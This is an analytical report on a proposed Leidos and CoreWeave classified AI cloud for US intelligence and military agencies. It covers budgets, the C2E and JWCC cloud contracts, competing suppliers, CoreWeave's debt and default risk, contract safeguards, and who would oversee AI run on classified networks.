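A long delay is quite possible. The Senate committee notes that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 on stopgap funding. An agency could still order a small AI service with operations money it already has, if the purchase didn't count as a new programme. According to War on the Rocks, the most realistic source of extra defence funding is a supplemental bill, which adds money outside the annual process. The change of control in Congress makes a large sum improbable in early 2027, but it does not end the demand, because the new Congress may also decide to pay for military AI through the regular bills.

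### What the classified budget hides

The intelligence agencies could pay for a service like this without it ever appearing in a public budget. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a total of $81.9 billion, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives another $50.0 billion. Both organisations keep nearly all the detail behind those totals secret.

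According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the national programme pays for all of the CIA and ODNI, and for strategic intelligence work at other agencies, such as the NSA. The military programme covers intelligence needs specific to the Department of War. Some projects get money from both, so an official who knew one budget line might not know a project's full cost.

The public therefore can't see how much the agencies spend on computing, which cloud companies they pay, or whether any agency has set aside money for new GPUs. An order worth $500 million would be less than 0.4 per cent of the combined $131.9 billion, so the absence of such an order from public documents is weak evidence that no agency wants the service.

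Delays in Congress still affect the agencies' secret spending. The Senate committee says its defence bill funds both the department and the Intelligence Community, so a stopgap restricts much of that spending too.

### The main cloud contracts

The CIA buys commercial cloud services for all the intelligence agencies. Konkel recounts that it signed a $600 million contract, known as C2S, with Amazon in 2013. Officials wanted more than one supplier for the successor, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). The CIA's draft *C2E CSP Statement of Work* (2020) gives "cloud diversity" as an objective set by the Intelligence Community's chief information officer.

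In November 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud computing contract, under which they compete for individual task orders, according to GovCon Wire's *Reports* (2020). The contract lasts 15 years. In a statement quoted in Cornillie's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*, the CIA welcomed "multiple industry partners" but did not name them; the names came from press reports.

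The military's counterpart is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which the Department of War uses to buy directly from cloud companies, without an integrator. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that the department had committed about $1 billion through JWCC by September. Amazon had 55 per cent of that and Microsoft 28 per cent, with Google and Oracle sharing the rest.

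| Contract | Buyer | Suppliers | Value | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2E | CIA, for all intelligence agencies | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | "Tens of billions" over 15 years | In use until about 2035 |
| Wild and Stormy | NSA | Amazon | Multibillion-dollar | Amazon holds it |
| JWCC | Department of War | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion ceiling, about $1 billion ordered | In use |
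| JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core | Department of War | The largest cloud companies | $21.6 billion ceiling over up to 10 years | Bids were due on 6 October |
| JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Premier | Department of War | Smaller clouds, software firms and start-ups | No ceiling announced | Final request for bids expected in early 2027 |

JWCC shows why a contract's ceiling should not be treated as revenue. After almost four years, orders had reached only about 11 per cent of the ceiling. Those orders total less than a twentieth of the $21 billion that Meta alone has committed to CoreWeave. Public contract data may leave out secret orders, so the true total could be higher.

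DISA is replacing JWCC with a marketplace that it will buy in parts. The plan is still changing, according to Jeff Marshall, who runs DISA's hosting and computing work and was quoted by MeriTalk. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that the draft requirements put more weight on AI, computing in the field and moving data between classification levels. Leidos and CoreWeave propose to offer AI and field computing, and a sealed site would need a way to move data between levels.

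The Core contract is for hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest general-purpose clouds. CoreWeave is more likely to qualify for the Premier contract, which will include "non-hyperscale infrastructure-as-a-service", meaning rented computing from smaller providers. DISA expects to choose the suppliers in the third quarter of 2027. But DISA's *JWCC UCM Industry Query on XaaS* (2026) describes a marketplace for services that already have a provisional authorization, and CoreWeave has not announced one.

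### How CoreWeave could be paid

CoreWeave would most likely start as a subcontractor to Leidos. The agency would pay Leidos, which would keep a share for integration and pay CoreWeave for the computing. CoreWeave would not need its own place on C2E or JWCC, but it would have less control over the price, and Leidos would have the relationship with the customer.

Leidos already has contracts with Cyber Command, the Army and the Air Force, but it can add a GPU cluster to one of them only if the new work falls within the scope of the original agreement. Otherwise, a competitor can protest that the government avoided a competition. A contract for planning software might cover the computers that run the software, but probably not a shared cloud for several agencies.

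CoreWeave could also supply one of the companies that hold C2E or JWCC contracts. There is a commercial precedent, since Microsoft has rented CoreWeave's GPUs. For classified work, Microsoft would have to bring a competitor's equipment and staff into its secure operation, and the government would have to approve the arrangement. The Premier contract would give CoreWeave direct access to military customers, but not before the second half of 2027.

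A new award is possible sooner, particularly from the CIA. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced a buying process meant to speed up its work with commercial companies. Amazon reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has said purchases that used to take 12 to 24 months now take less than six. Faster contracting would help a newcomer, but it would not speed up the approval of a building or a computer system.

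An agency unsure about the service could start with a prototype agreement, like the $99 million one that Leidos signed with Cyber Command in October. The agency might pay for eight servers and a few months of tests. If it held an open competition for the prototype and the tests succeeded, it could often award a larger contract without a second competition. A prototype would suit an untested service better than a large order would, because the agency would see how the platform performs in a sealed room before committing much money.

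### What the rivals already run

Amazon has the longest record in classified cloud computing. According to its own history, it opened an air-gapped Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. A region is a group of data centres that customers use as one cloud. The NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, announced in June 2026 that it had set up a cloud with Amazon for secret data about weapons.

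| Supplier | What it operates for classified work | Highest level | GPU capacity for classified work | Announced investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Secret and Top Secret regions, and a Secret cloud for contractors | Top Secret | 100,000 planned for Secret work and above; current number not public | Up to $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, shared with unclassified government work |
| Microsoft | Secret and Top Secret clouds | Top Secret | Not public | No separate figure |
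| Google | Air-gapped data-centre cloud, and a portable version | Top Secret; Secret for the portable version | Not public | Joint investment with General Dynamics, amount not public |
| Oracle | Secret and Top Secret regions | Top Secret | Not public | No separate figure |
| CoreWeave with Leidos | Nothing announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

*AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon and NVIDIA plan to install the 100,000 GPUs in secure Amazon facilities for federal and national security work. They are part of an expansion of 2 million GPUs in 2027 and 2028, but neither company has given a date for the government's share. At the two kilowatts per GPU assumed earlier, the 100,000 GPUs would need about 200 megawatts. They would equal 46 of the five-megawatt sites in the earlier example.

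If Amazon put all 100,000 in one cluster, the cluster could train the earlier estimate's 400-billion-weight model in about ten days. Amazon will probably spread them over several sites and classification levels, and no single agency will get them all. Even 10,000 would be far more than the first Leidos and CoreWeave site is likely to hold.

Google's offer is the closest in form to the Leidos and CoreWeave partnership because it also pairs an integrator with a cloud company. General Dynamics, whose information technology business GDIT competes with Leidos, has agreed to invest with Google in AI for units with poor or no communications. They use a rugged, portable version of Google Distributed Cloud that is authorized for Secret data and works offline. GDIT demonstrated it during Mobility Guardian 2025, an Air Force exercise in the Pacific. Leidos and CoreWeave have described a product for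 use in the field but do not yet have an authorized one.

No other neocloud is known to run a classified service. NVIDIA is a more serious competitor for government spending. It supplies the chips for Amazon's plan and has its own agreement to put AI on secret military networks. If Congress funds AI Arsenal, the government could buy NVIDIA's hardware through a server maker and hire a contractor to run it, without renting from any cloud company.

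### Amazon's June offer

Contractors that work on secret programmes have usually had to build their own computer rooms. In June, Amazon launched AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets them do that work on Amazon's machines instead. Konkel reports that the service has a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6 and that Amazon expects it to cut the time to set up a secret system from months to days. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it.

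Amazon is also offering contractors and research centres up to $20 million in credits to help them move to its service. CoreWeave Federal sells to defence contractors too, so it now competes with Amazon, which has an approved product. Leidos itself could use Amazon's service, which is open to contractors with the necessary clearances.

In its larger offer, Amazon will give the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits through October 2030, using its existing place on C2E. An agency earns the credits by moving work from its own computers to Amazon's and, according to Channel Dive, must reach migration milestones to receive them. Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would use the credits.

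The $1 billion in credits comes to about $13 million per agency per year if spread evenly over 18 agencies and a little more than four years. That is small compared with an $81.9 billion budget, but it could pay for the awkward work of moving old systems. Amazon presents the programme partly as a cure for "rigid vendor lock-in", but an agency that accepts may become dependent on Amazon instead, since its data and staff habits will be tied to Amazon's services. The credits also encourage agencies to put their data where Amazon already has GPUs, which makes it harder for CoreWeave to win the AI work later.

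### Is there room for a specialist?

CoreWeave's best argument is performance. It built its cloud for large AI jobs, and it was the only company in the top tier of SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds. An agency training a model across thousands of chips would benefit from engineers who run such jobs every day. But SemiAnalysis rated a commercial service with CoreWeave's own experts on call, and a sealed site may not have that support. For a cluster of eight servers, the difference between competent suppliers may be too small to matter.

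Price is harder to judge because the companies haven't published one. CoreWeave can keep commercial prices down by filling its GPUs with work from many customers, but a sealed site can't rent idle chips to outsiders. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to own and run, and the agency uses it half the time, each useful hour costs $6. Amazon's classified regions have the same problem, but they already serve many agencies, so one agency can use capacity that another leaves idle. The fairest test would be to give each supplier the same training job and compare the full cost, including security staff, spare parts and idle time.

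A new supplier would also reduce the government's dependence on a few large companies. Amazon and Microsoft have 83 per cent of the known JWCC orders. The CIA wanted several suppliers when it designed C2E, and the Pentagon's trouble with Anthropic has since shown how disruptive relying on one can be. CoreWeave would add another operator, but its racks use NVIDIA chips, as do those in Amazon's federal plan, so a shortage of those chips or a flaw in them would affect both.

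The incumbents' strongest advantage is that they already have approved systems and agency data in place. An agency whose reports are in Amazon's Top Secret region can use GPUs there without building a new site. Copying the reports to CoreWeave would take a little over nine days per petabyte (a million gigabytes) on a link of 10 gigabits per second. Deciding who may see the copies, setting up the same access rules in the new system and getting the connection approved would take longer. The large clouds can also withstand years of delay more easily than CoreWeave, which borrows heavily.

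For most agencies, an incumbent is the sensible default, especially for using existing models and small fine-tuning jobs. A specialist makes more sense when an agency needs a large dedicated cluster and the incumbents can't supply the GPUs in time. Mazol's complaint about the shortage of secure computing suggests that they may not be able to. If Amazon delivers its 100,000 GPUs on schedule, agencies will have less reason to choose CoreWeave.

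Leidos can do well whether agencies choose CoreWeave or a larger cloud company. Its $454.9 million Cloud One contract with the Air Force already involves all four large clouds, and Leidos hopes that other military organisations will adopt the system it builds, according to ASDNews. GovCon Wire reports that Microsoft also won a $170.4 million task order in January 2026 to continue its own work on Cloud One, so the Air Force pays at least one of the cloud companies separately from Leidos. If an agency likes the AI services in the July release but prefers Amazon's GPUs, Leidos could offer to integrate those instead, and CoreWeave would have to find another way to sell to that agency.

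## Why do the two companies want this business, and can CoreWeave afford it?

The partnership would let Leidos sell more AI work without buying the computers, and it would give CoreWeave a customer that pays reliably and doesn't depend on the AI boom. CoreWeave can afford a small classified site, because the hardware would cost about as much as the company spends on equipment in a day. But CoreWeave loses money and owes about $46.9 billion, so an agency would need protection in case the company failed or gave up on government work.

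### How each company earns money

Leidos mostly sells its employees' expertise and its ability to run government programmes. Its largest award in the second quarter of 2026 was $475 million to support a system that finds faults in F-16 electronics, and another was $456 million to run a counselling and advice service for military families. *Leidos Lifts 2026 Guidance After Q2 Revenue Climbs 7 Percent to $4.6B* (Smith, 2026) reports that operations brought in $793 million in cash that quarter, and $761 million remained after capital spending. Leidos therefore spent about $32 million on equipment and other long-term assets.

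CoreWeave borrows to buy GPUs, installs them in data centres and rents them out, mostly on multi-year contracts. The rent has to cover the running costs, the interest and the loan itself before the chips lose their value. Customers who had committed in advance provided 98 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). CoreWeave paid $9.4 billion for equipment that quarter, nearly 300 times what Leidos spent in the second quarter.

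Leidos could offer agencies a large GPU platform while CoreWeave does most of the borrowing. Leidos also has reason to look for new work, because government customers can cut a programme at short notice. In 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended incentive payments to all the companies that carry out its disability examinations, including Leidos. CoreWeave needs a partner that has cleared staff and existing contracts and can sponsor its security clearance. Building these capabilities alone would take CoreWeave years.

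Leidos had third-quarter revenue of $4.63 billion, slightly less than the $4.71 billion analysts expected (Lincoln, 2026, *Leidos (NYSE:LDOS) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results*). Its backlog was $48.7 billion at the end of the second quarter. Its management has made no known statement to investors about the CoreWeave deal. Leidos published its second-quarter results five days after the deal's announcement, and in the comment Smith quotes, chief executive Tom Bell pointed to growth in defence technology, energy infrastructure and cyber.

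### CoreWeave's third quarter

CoreWeave is growing very quickly, but its interest bill is growing too. The latest figures in the table come from CoreWeave's results statement of 10 November, as reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). The customer shares are from Sean, the other second-quarter figures are mainly from Gerut, and the earlier backlog is from *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

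| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest costs | $310 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $626 million | $709 million |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $55.6 billion | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 67 per cent | 36 per cent | 30 per cent |

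The company made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter, after three quarterly operating losses. That covered about a quarter of its interest, leaving it $639 million short. Other items account for the remaining $70 million of the net loss.

Global Data Center Hub calculates that CoreWeave's operating profit will still not cover its interest in the fourth quarter. CoreWeave expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion, while its forecasts imply an adjusted operating profit of $747 million to $847 million. The profit figure would be even lower if it included the cost of paying employees in shares.

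CoreWeave's cash figures look worse than its loss. Operations brought in $1.98 billion in the third quarter, but that included a $2.13 billion increase in payments for services the company had yet to deliver. After paying for equipment, CoreWeave was $7.5 billion short, and lenders covered most of the gap.

### The October sell-off

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 per cent of their value in October, according to trend's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026). They fell about 15.5 per cent on 14 October, their worst day since February. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no single clear cause, but US inflation figures published that morning were higher than expected and pushed up interest rates. Higher rates hurt CoreWeave more than most technology companies because it borrows so much. BCA Research, an investment research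 firm, called it "a highly indebted play on future data center demand", as quoted in KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses*.

CoreWeave's bonds also fell in price. A bond's yield is the annual return for someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is due, so the yield rises when the price falls. CoreWeave bonds issued in June at 9.675 per cent were yielding about 15 per cent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and the yield on another bond briefly passed 16 per cent. The payments CoreWeave owed on these bonds did not change, but investors would probably have demanded a similar return on any new unsecured bond, and few data centres earn enough to pay that much.

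BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a nearly 63 per cent chance of default within five years. The insurance cost about 10 per cent of the insured sum per year. If bondholders recover half their money after a default, that price implies a default risk of about 20 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over five years. If they recover only 40 per cent, the five-year figure is about 57 per cent. Sellers of the insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so the true chance is probably lower than either figure. Still, the implied five-year chance had been only about 30 per cent a year earlier.

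CoreWeave's shares rose more than 5 per cent in late trading on 10 November, after it reported third-quarter results. Even so, its market value was about $27 billion, well below what it owed.

### The case against CoreWeave, and management's answer

Critics fear that demand for AI computing will weaken while CoreWeave is still paying for its chips, or that newer chips will make CoreWeave's obsolete. John Atkins of the data company PitchBook told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative borrowing that would need refinancing at "punishingly high rates". Dina quotes an unnamed analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

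So far, older chips have held their value better than the critics expected. CoreWeave's managers said GPUs from two earlier generations were renting for 30 to 50 per cent more than in the second quarter. But the increase reflects a shortage, and rents will probably fall when supply catches up.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff in October that at times "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". He mainly argues that the company signs contracts before it spends money, so lenders can see who will pay them back. Analysts at the bank Truist also think the funding worries are exaggerated, because rising prices and customer prepayments reduce the need for outside money.

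Intrator's argument is a good answer to the fear of empty data centres, but a weaker one to the risk that a large customer can't pay or a site opens late. CoreWeave has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but uses only about 1.7 gigawatts, and it earns nothing from the rest until it has installed working chips there. In November it raised its revenue and spending forecasts but left its year-end target for active power at just over 1.85 gigawatts.

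CoreWeave now wants its customers to provide much more of its funding. It expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the three months from November, including more than $3 billion for equipment already running. Without the rise in customer advances, CoreWeave would have been about $9.6 billion short in the third quarter, so the expected $9 billion would nearly cover a shortfall of that size. Intrator told analysts that most of the capital for 2027 would come from customer prepayments and hardware partners such as NVIDIA (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

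CoreWeave is also changing how it borrows. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. Instead it plans a loan to be repaid from a set of customer contracts. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7 to 7.5 per cent, about half that of its ordinary bonds, because lenders would have a claim on payments from customers with better credit than CoreWeave's. The plan is sensible, but it works only for contracts that lenders trust, and it does not reduce CoreWeave's existing debt.

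### Can it afford a classified site?

A small classified site would hardly change CoreWeave's finances. If each GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and network, the 2,160 GPUs in the five-megawatt site described earlier would cost $108 million. That is slightly more than the average of $103 million a day that CoreWeave spent on equipment in the third quarter. The secure building would cost extra, though an agency might already have one.

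A cluster of 16,000 GPUs, enough to train a large model from scratch, would cost $800 million at the same price. Interest on a loan of that size would be $120 million a year at 15 per cent, or $58 million at 7.25 per cent. CoreWeave would need either a contract its lenders accept or an agency willing to buy the hardware itself. Intrator's rule is that contracts come first, so CoreWeave should not build either site before it has an order.

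### Would federal work reduce its dependence on a few customers?

CoreWeave has long relied on very few customers. *Primary documents*, which reproduces part of its annual filing, shows that two customers provided about 77 per cent of its revenue in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the two largest provided 54 per cent (30 and 24 per cent). The filing identifies them only by letter, and Sean warns that CoreWeave may reassign the letters between periods. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are known customers, but the letters don't show which is the largest.

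The company has reduced this dependence without the government's help. Customers that each accounted for less than 10 per cent of revenue together brought in about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $450 million a year earlier. In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that its new contracts with Meta and OpenAI were "a diversification away from any single customer" (*Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). By then its largest customer accounted for no more than about 35 per cent of the backlog, down from about 85 per cent at the start of the year.

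A federal contract worth $1 billion would increase the $132.5 billion backlog by about 0.75 per cent. Spread evenly over five years, it would bring in $50 million a quarter, which would have lowered the largest customer's share of third-quarter revenue from 30 per cent to 29.6 per cent. A first site may bring in less than $1 billion. If the agency paid $3 per GPU hour, the illustrative cost used earlier, renting 2,160 GPUs around the clock would bring in about $57 million a year.

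The government would have to spend about $1.6 billion a year with CoreWeave to account for 10 per cent of the company's revenue. That is more than the military is known to have ordered through JWCC in almost four years. Federal work therefore won't make CoreWeave much less dependent on a few customers in the foreseeable future.

A better argument for the business is that it could survive a collapse in commercial demand. CoreWeave's largest known customers all need the AI boom to continue and could cut their orders at the same time, but intelligence agencies would still have reports to analyse. Federal income could also grow if CoreWeave's first site worked well, since other agencies would see a supplier with an approved system. CoreWeave therefore has reasons to enter the market early, but the income would be too small to help with its current debt.

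### Why government contracts are awkward for lenders

The US government is about as reliable a payer as a company can find. Lenders would like that, but they also want to know how many years of payments the customer has committed to, and agencies usually commit to only one year at a time.

Leidos's accounts show that only $10.2 billion of its $48.7 billion backlog, or 21 per cent, was funded, meaning that the government had already provided the money. Leidos can accept this because it owns little expensive equipment and can move its staff to other work. But CoreWeave has to pay for the chips at the start, and a lender may count only the first year of a five-year federal contract as secure income.

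The government can also end most contracts early for its own convenience. It then pays for the work done, a reasonable profit on that work and some of the supplier's closing costs, but not the profit the supplier expected from later years. If CoreWeave spread the $108 million cost of the hardware over five years, it would need to recover $21.6 million a year. If an agency left after the first year, CoreWeave would still have $86.4 million to recover.

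The chips might have to stay in the sealed facility (SCIF), so CoreWeave could not count on renting them to someone else. They would also be poor collateral, because a lender can't send people in to repossess them.

Prepayment, which is central to CoreWeave's plan for 2027, is also difficult for federal agencies. Federal law generally bars them from paying for a service before they receive it. Some commercial purchases are exempt, but an agency with one year's funding can rarely pay several years ahead.

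Two arrangements could make the deal safer for CoreWeave. Some agencies can sign a multi-year contract with a cancellation charge, which would cover part of the hardware's cost if Congress later withheld the money. In the example, the charge could start at $86.4 million after the first year and fall by $21.6 million each year. Or the government could buy the machines and pay CoreWeave to run them. That would remove most of the financing problem, but CoreWeave would give up the rent from the chips and earn a smaller fee, closer to what Leidos earns.

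### What if the supplier failed?

A CoreWeave bankruptcy would not necessarily shut down the service. US companies that can't pay their debts often keep operating under a court's protection while they negotiate with lenders. An air-gapped site that never had a connection to CoreWeave's headquarters would also keep running, so analysts could still query their models.

Later, security updates might stop, engineers would look for other jobs, and suppliers might demand cash before sending spare parts. A site without parts or specialists would gradually lose capacity as its hardware failed. The company could also ask the court to release it from an unprofitable contract, or sell the business to a foreign buyer whose ownership would threaten its clearance.

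A complete shutdown is less likely but would be much more disruptive. When the cloud storage company Nirvanix shut down in 2013, it initially gave customers about two weeks to remove their data. Two weeks would leave the agency little time to spare when copying a petabyte out of a CoreWeave site, and it would also need another approved system ready to receive the data.

CoreWeave might also lose interest in the partnership long before it ran out of money. To save cash, managers could move their best engineers to Meta or OpenAI projects and leave a small federal site with slow repairs and old software. This is probably the most likely way for the partnership to fail, because a contract worth less than 1 per cent of CoreWeave's backlog would be easy to neglect.

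An agency could protect itself with terms such as these:

| Danger | Contract term | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders claim the machines | The government owns them, or can buy them at an agreed price, and CoreWeave may not pledge them for loans | The agency has to find the purchase money |
| The agency loses the right to use the software | A licence that continues after a failure, with the source code and instructions stored on site | Someone must know how to maintain the code |
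| CoreWeave's specialists leave | Leidos trains its own cleared staff and may hire the site team | Paying for extra staff raises the price |
| Spare parts stop arriving | Six months of spares on site, already paid for | Some parts will become outdated |
| An unsuitable buyer takes over | Early notice of a sale and a right to leave | Moving to another supplier takes months |
| CoreWeave neglects the site | Minimum staffing, repair deadlines and financial penalties | Penalties are worth little if the company has no cash |

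The agency's rights should begin before CoreWeave files for bankruptcy, when it misses a repair deadline or its cash falls below an agreed level. US bankruptcy law often prevents a customer from ending a contract just because the supplier has filed. The law usually lets a customer keep using licensed software after a bankrupt supplier abandons the licence, but it doesn't require the supplier to fix faults.

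Keeping the federal equipment in a separate company that does not guarantee CoreWeave's other loans would also help, because lenders would find it harder to claim the classified site. If CoreWeave defaults, lenders holding $41.6 billion of its debt can pursue CoreWeave itself, not only the chips they financed. The separate company would still depend on CoreWeave for software and engineers.

If Leidos held the main contract, it would still owe the agency a working service after CoreWeave, its subcontractor, failed. The agency should find out in advance whether Leidos could provide one. To test this, Leidos's staff could run the site for a month each year without CoreWeave's help, replacing failed parts from the stock and installing a software update they had built themselves.

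## Who would oversee AI that runs on a classified cloud?

The agency using the cloud would do most of the oversight itself. Its inspector general and a few committees of Congress could examine its work, usually afterward. The company that made the model might see nothing. The main civilian rules on federal AI exempt national security systems. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not cover Leidos or CoreWeave.

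### What the release promises

In the July release, CoreWeave and Leidos list "auditability" and "model governance" among the design's "foundational requirements". Neither company has published details of what it means by these terms.

Auditability means that someone can reconstruct what the system did. For the earlier question about the air-defence unit, a useful record would include who asked, the exact version of each model, the passages the search returned, the draft answer, and what the analyst changed before sending it on. The site would also have to log every change to the access rules and keep all these records where the people they describe can't edit them.

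Records of this kind have exposed misuse. The FBI can search some of the communications that the government collects under Section 702, a surveillance law, and it must record its searches. Justice Department reviewers checked those records, and a court opinion released in May 2023 described about 278,000 improper searches, including some on people arrested at protests in 2020.

Such logs take little space to store but a lot of staff time to read. The agency in the earlier estimate has 100,000 users who each ask one long question an hour. In an eight-hour day they would produce 800,000 questions and about 32 gigabytes of text, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of just 1 per cent of the questions, the agency would need more than 80 of them working full time. A model could pick out suspicious cases for them, but people would still have to check a random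 sample of the cases it passed over.

Under model governance, the agency would keep a register of its models and the tasks permitted for each. It would test each model on past cases before using it, with a pass mark set in advance, and test it again after every fine-tuning. A named official would be responsible for the result and could reject the model. The authorizing official who approves the computer system is not well suited to this role, because that official's job is to accept security risk, and a secure system can still run a vision model that mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers.

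### Who could see a problem, and who could stop it

The table assumes an air-gapped site with Leidos as the main contractor. The contract would settle some of the details.

| Who | What they could see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Everything the site records | Any model, at once |
| Its inspector general | Records and staff, on request | Nothing directly; it reports and recommends |
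| Congressional committees | What the agency tells them or they demand | Future money, or a practice they ban by law |
| Leidos | The systems it runs for the agency | A faulty service, within its contract |
| CoreWeave | The hardware and scheduling software, if it has cleared staff on site | Future updates and support |
| The model's developer | Only what the agency chooses to report | Future versions, but not the copy already inside |

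Only the agency can act quickly, but it also has the most to lose by admitting a mistake. Inspectors general are meant to correct for that. They work inside an agency but report to both its head and Congress. The CIA's director and the secretary of war can each block an investigation on national security grounds, though they must then tell Congress.

Inspectors general also have less job security than they did. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. Eight sued, and a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

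The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The armed services and appropriations committees oversee military use. Democrats will chair all of these committees from January 2027, which makes tough questioning of the administration more likely. But committees can only ask about models they know exist, so much depends on what the agencies choose to tell them. Contractor employees with security clearances can also take an urgent concern to the Intelligence Community's inspector general, who can pass it to Congress.

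### Which rules apply

US law treats a computer system as a national security system if it serves intelligence work, military command or weapons, or if it holds classified information. The planned cloud would qualify on several of these grounds.

AI that runs on a classified cloud falls outside the main federal rules on AI, because they exempt national security systems. The rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal its decisions.

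President Biden issued a separate memorandum for those systems in October 2024. It set up governance frameworks for the government's own use of AI, according to AGORA's summary in *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The accompanying framework banned some uses, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required extra checks on others. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which speeds up AI adoption and revokes some of the Biden-era restrictions, as explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

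NSPM-11 is the main presidential directive on AI for the planned cloud's users. IANS's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) quotes its aim that systems in use be "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability up the chain of command. That accountability stays within the executive branch, so it doesn't provide an outside check. The memorandum also calls on agencies to protect advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

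One provision requires the companies to get approval before they alter a model that the military is using, according to Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. This protects a commander from a model that suddenly behaves differently, but it also means that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw has to wait for permission to fix it.

A separate executive order from June 2026 gives the government 30 days to review powerful new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The review is meant to let officials see such models before the public does. A version that an agency fine-tunes on secret reports will never reach the public, so the order probably won't lead to a review of it.

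Older laws apply whatever software an agency uses. Surveillance law limits how agencies collect and search Americans' communications. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, as issued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the military develops or fields them, and requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it doesn't cover most intelligence analysis.

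### Does the White House Accord reach CoreWeave?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary promises by companies that develop advanced models. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Trump and six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Leidos and CoreWeave did not sign, and *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) does not include either among the guests at that day's meeting.

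The White House accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Developers are asked to control what their models can do in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices.

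Running a cloud does not bring a company under the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest suppliers under the military's main cloud contract, had people at the lunch but did not sign. Google signed, but its promises concern the models it develops.

The accord could apply to the planned cloud indirectly, through the models that run on it. Four of the six signatories (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) also agreed in May to put their AI on the military's classified networks. If an agency licensed a model from one of them, the developer's auditor would have checked the developer's own controls. The auditor would have no right to enter the agency's secure facility, and a report on the public model may not apply to a version fine-tuned there.

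In early December the six companies agreed on a timetable. Each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

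A White House task force, which adopted its charter in October, follows up on the accord (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is one of the vice chairs. Their organisations also want to use these companies' models quickly and widely, which gives them bargaining power over the developers but makes them less likely to press for checks on government use.

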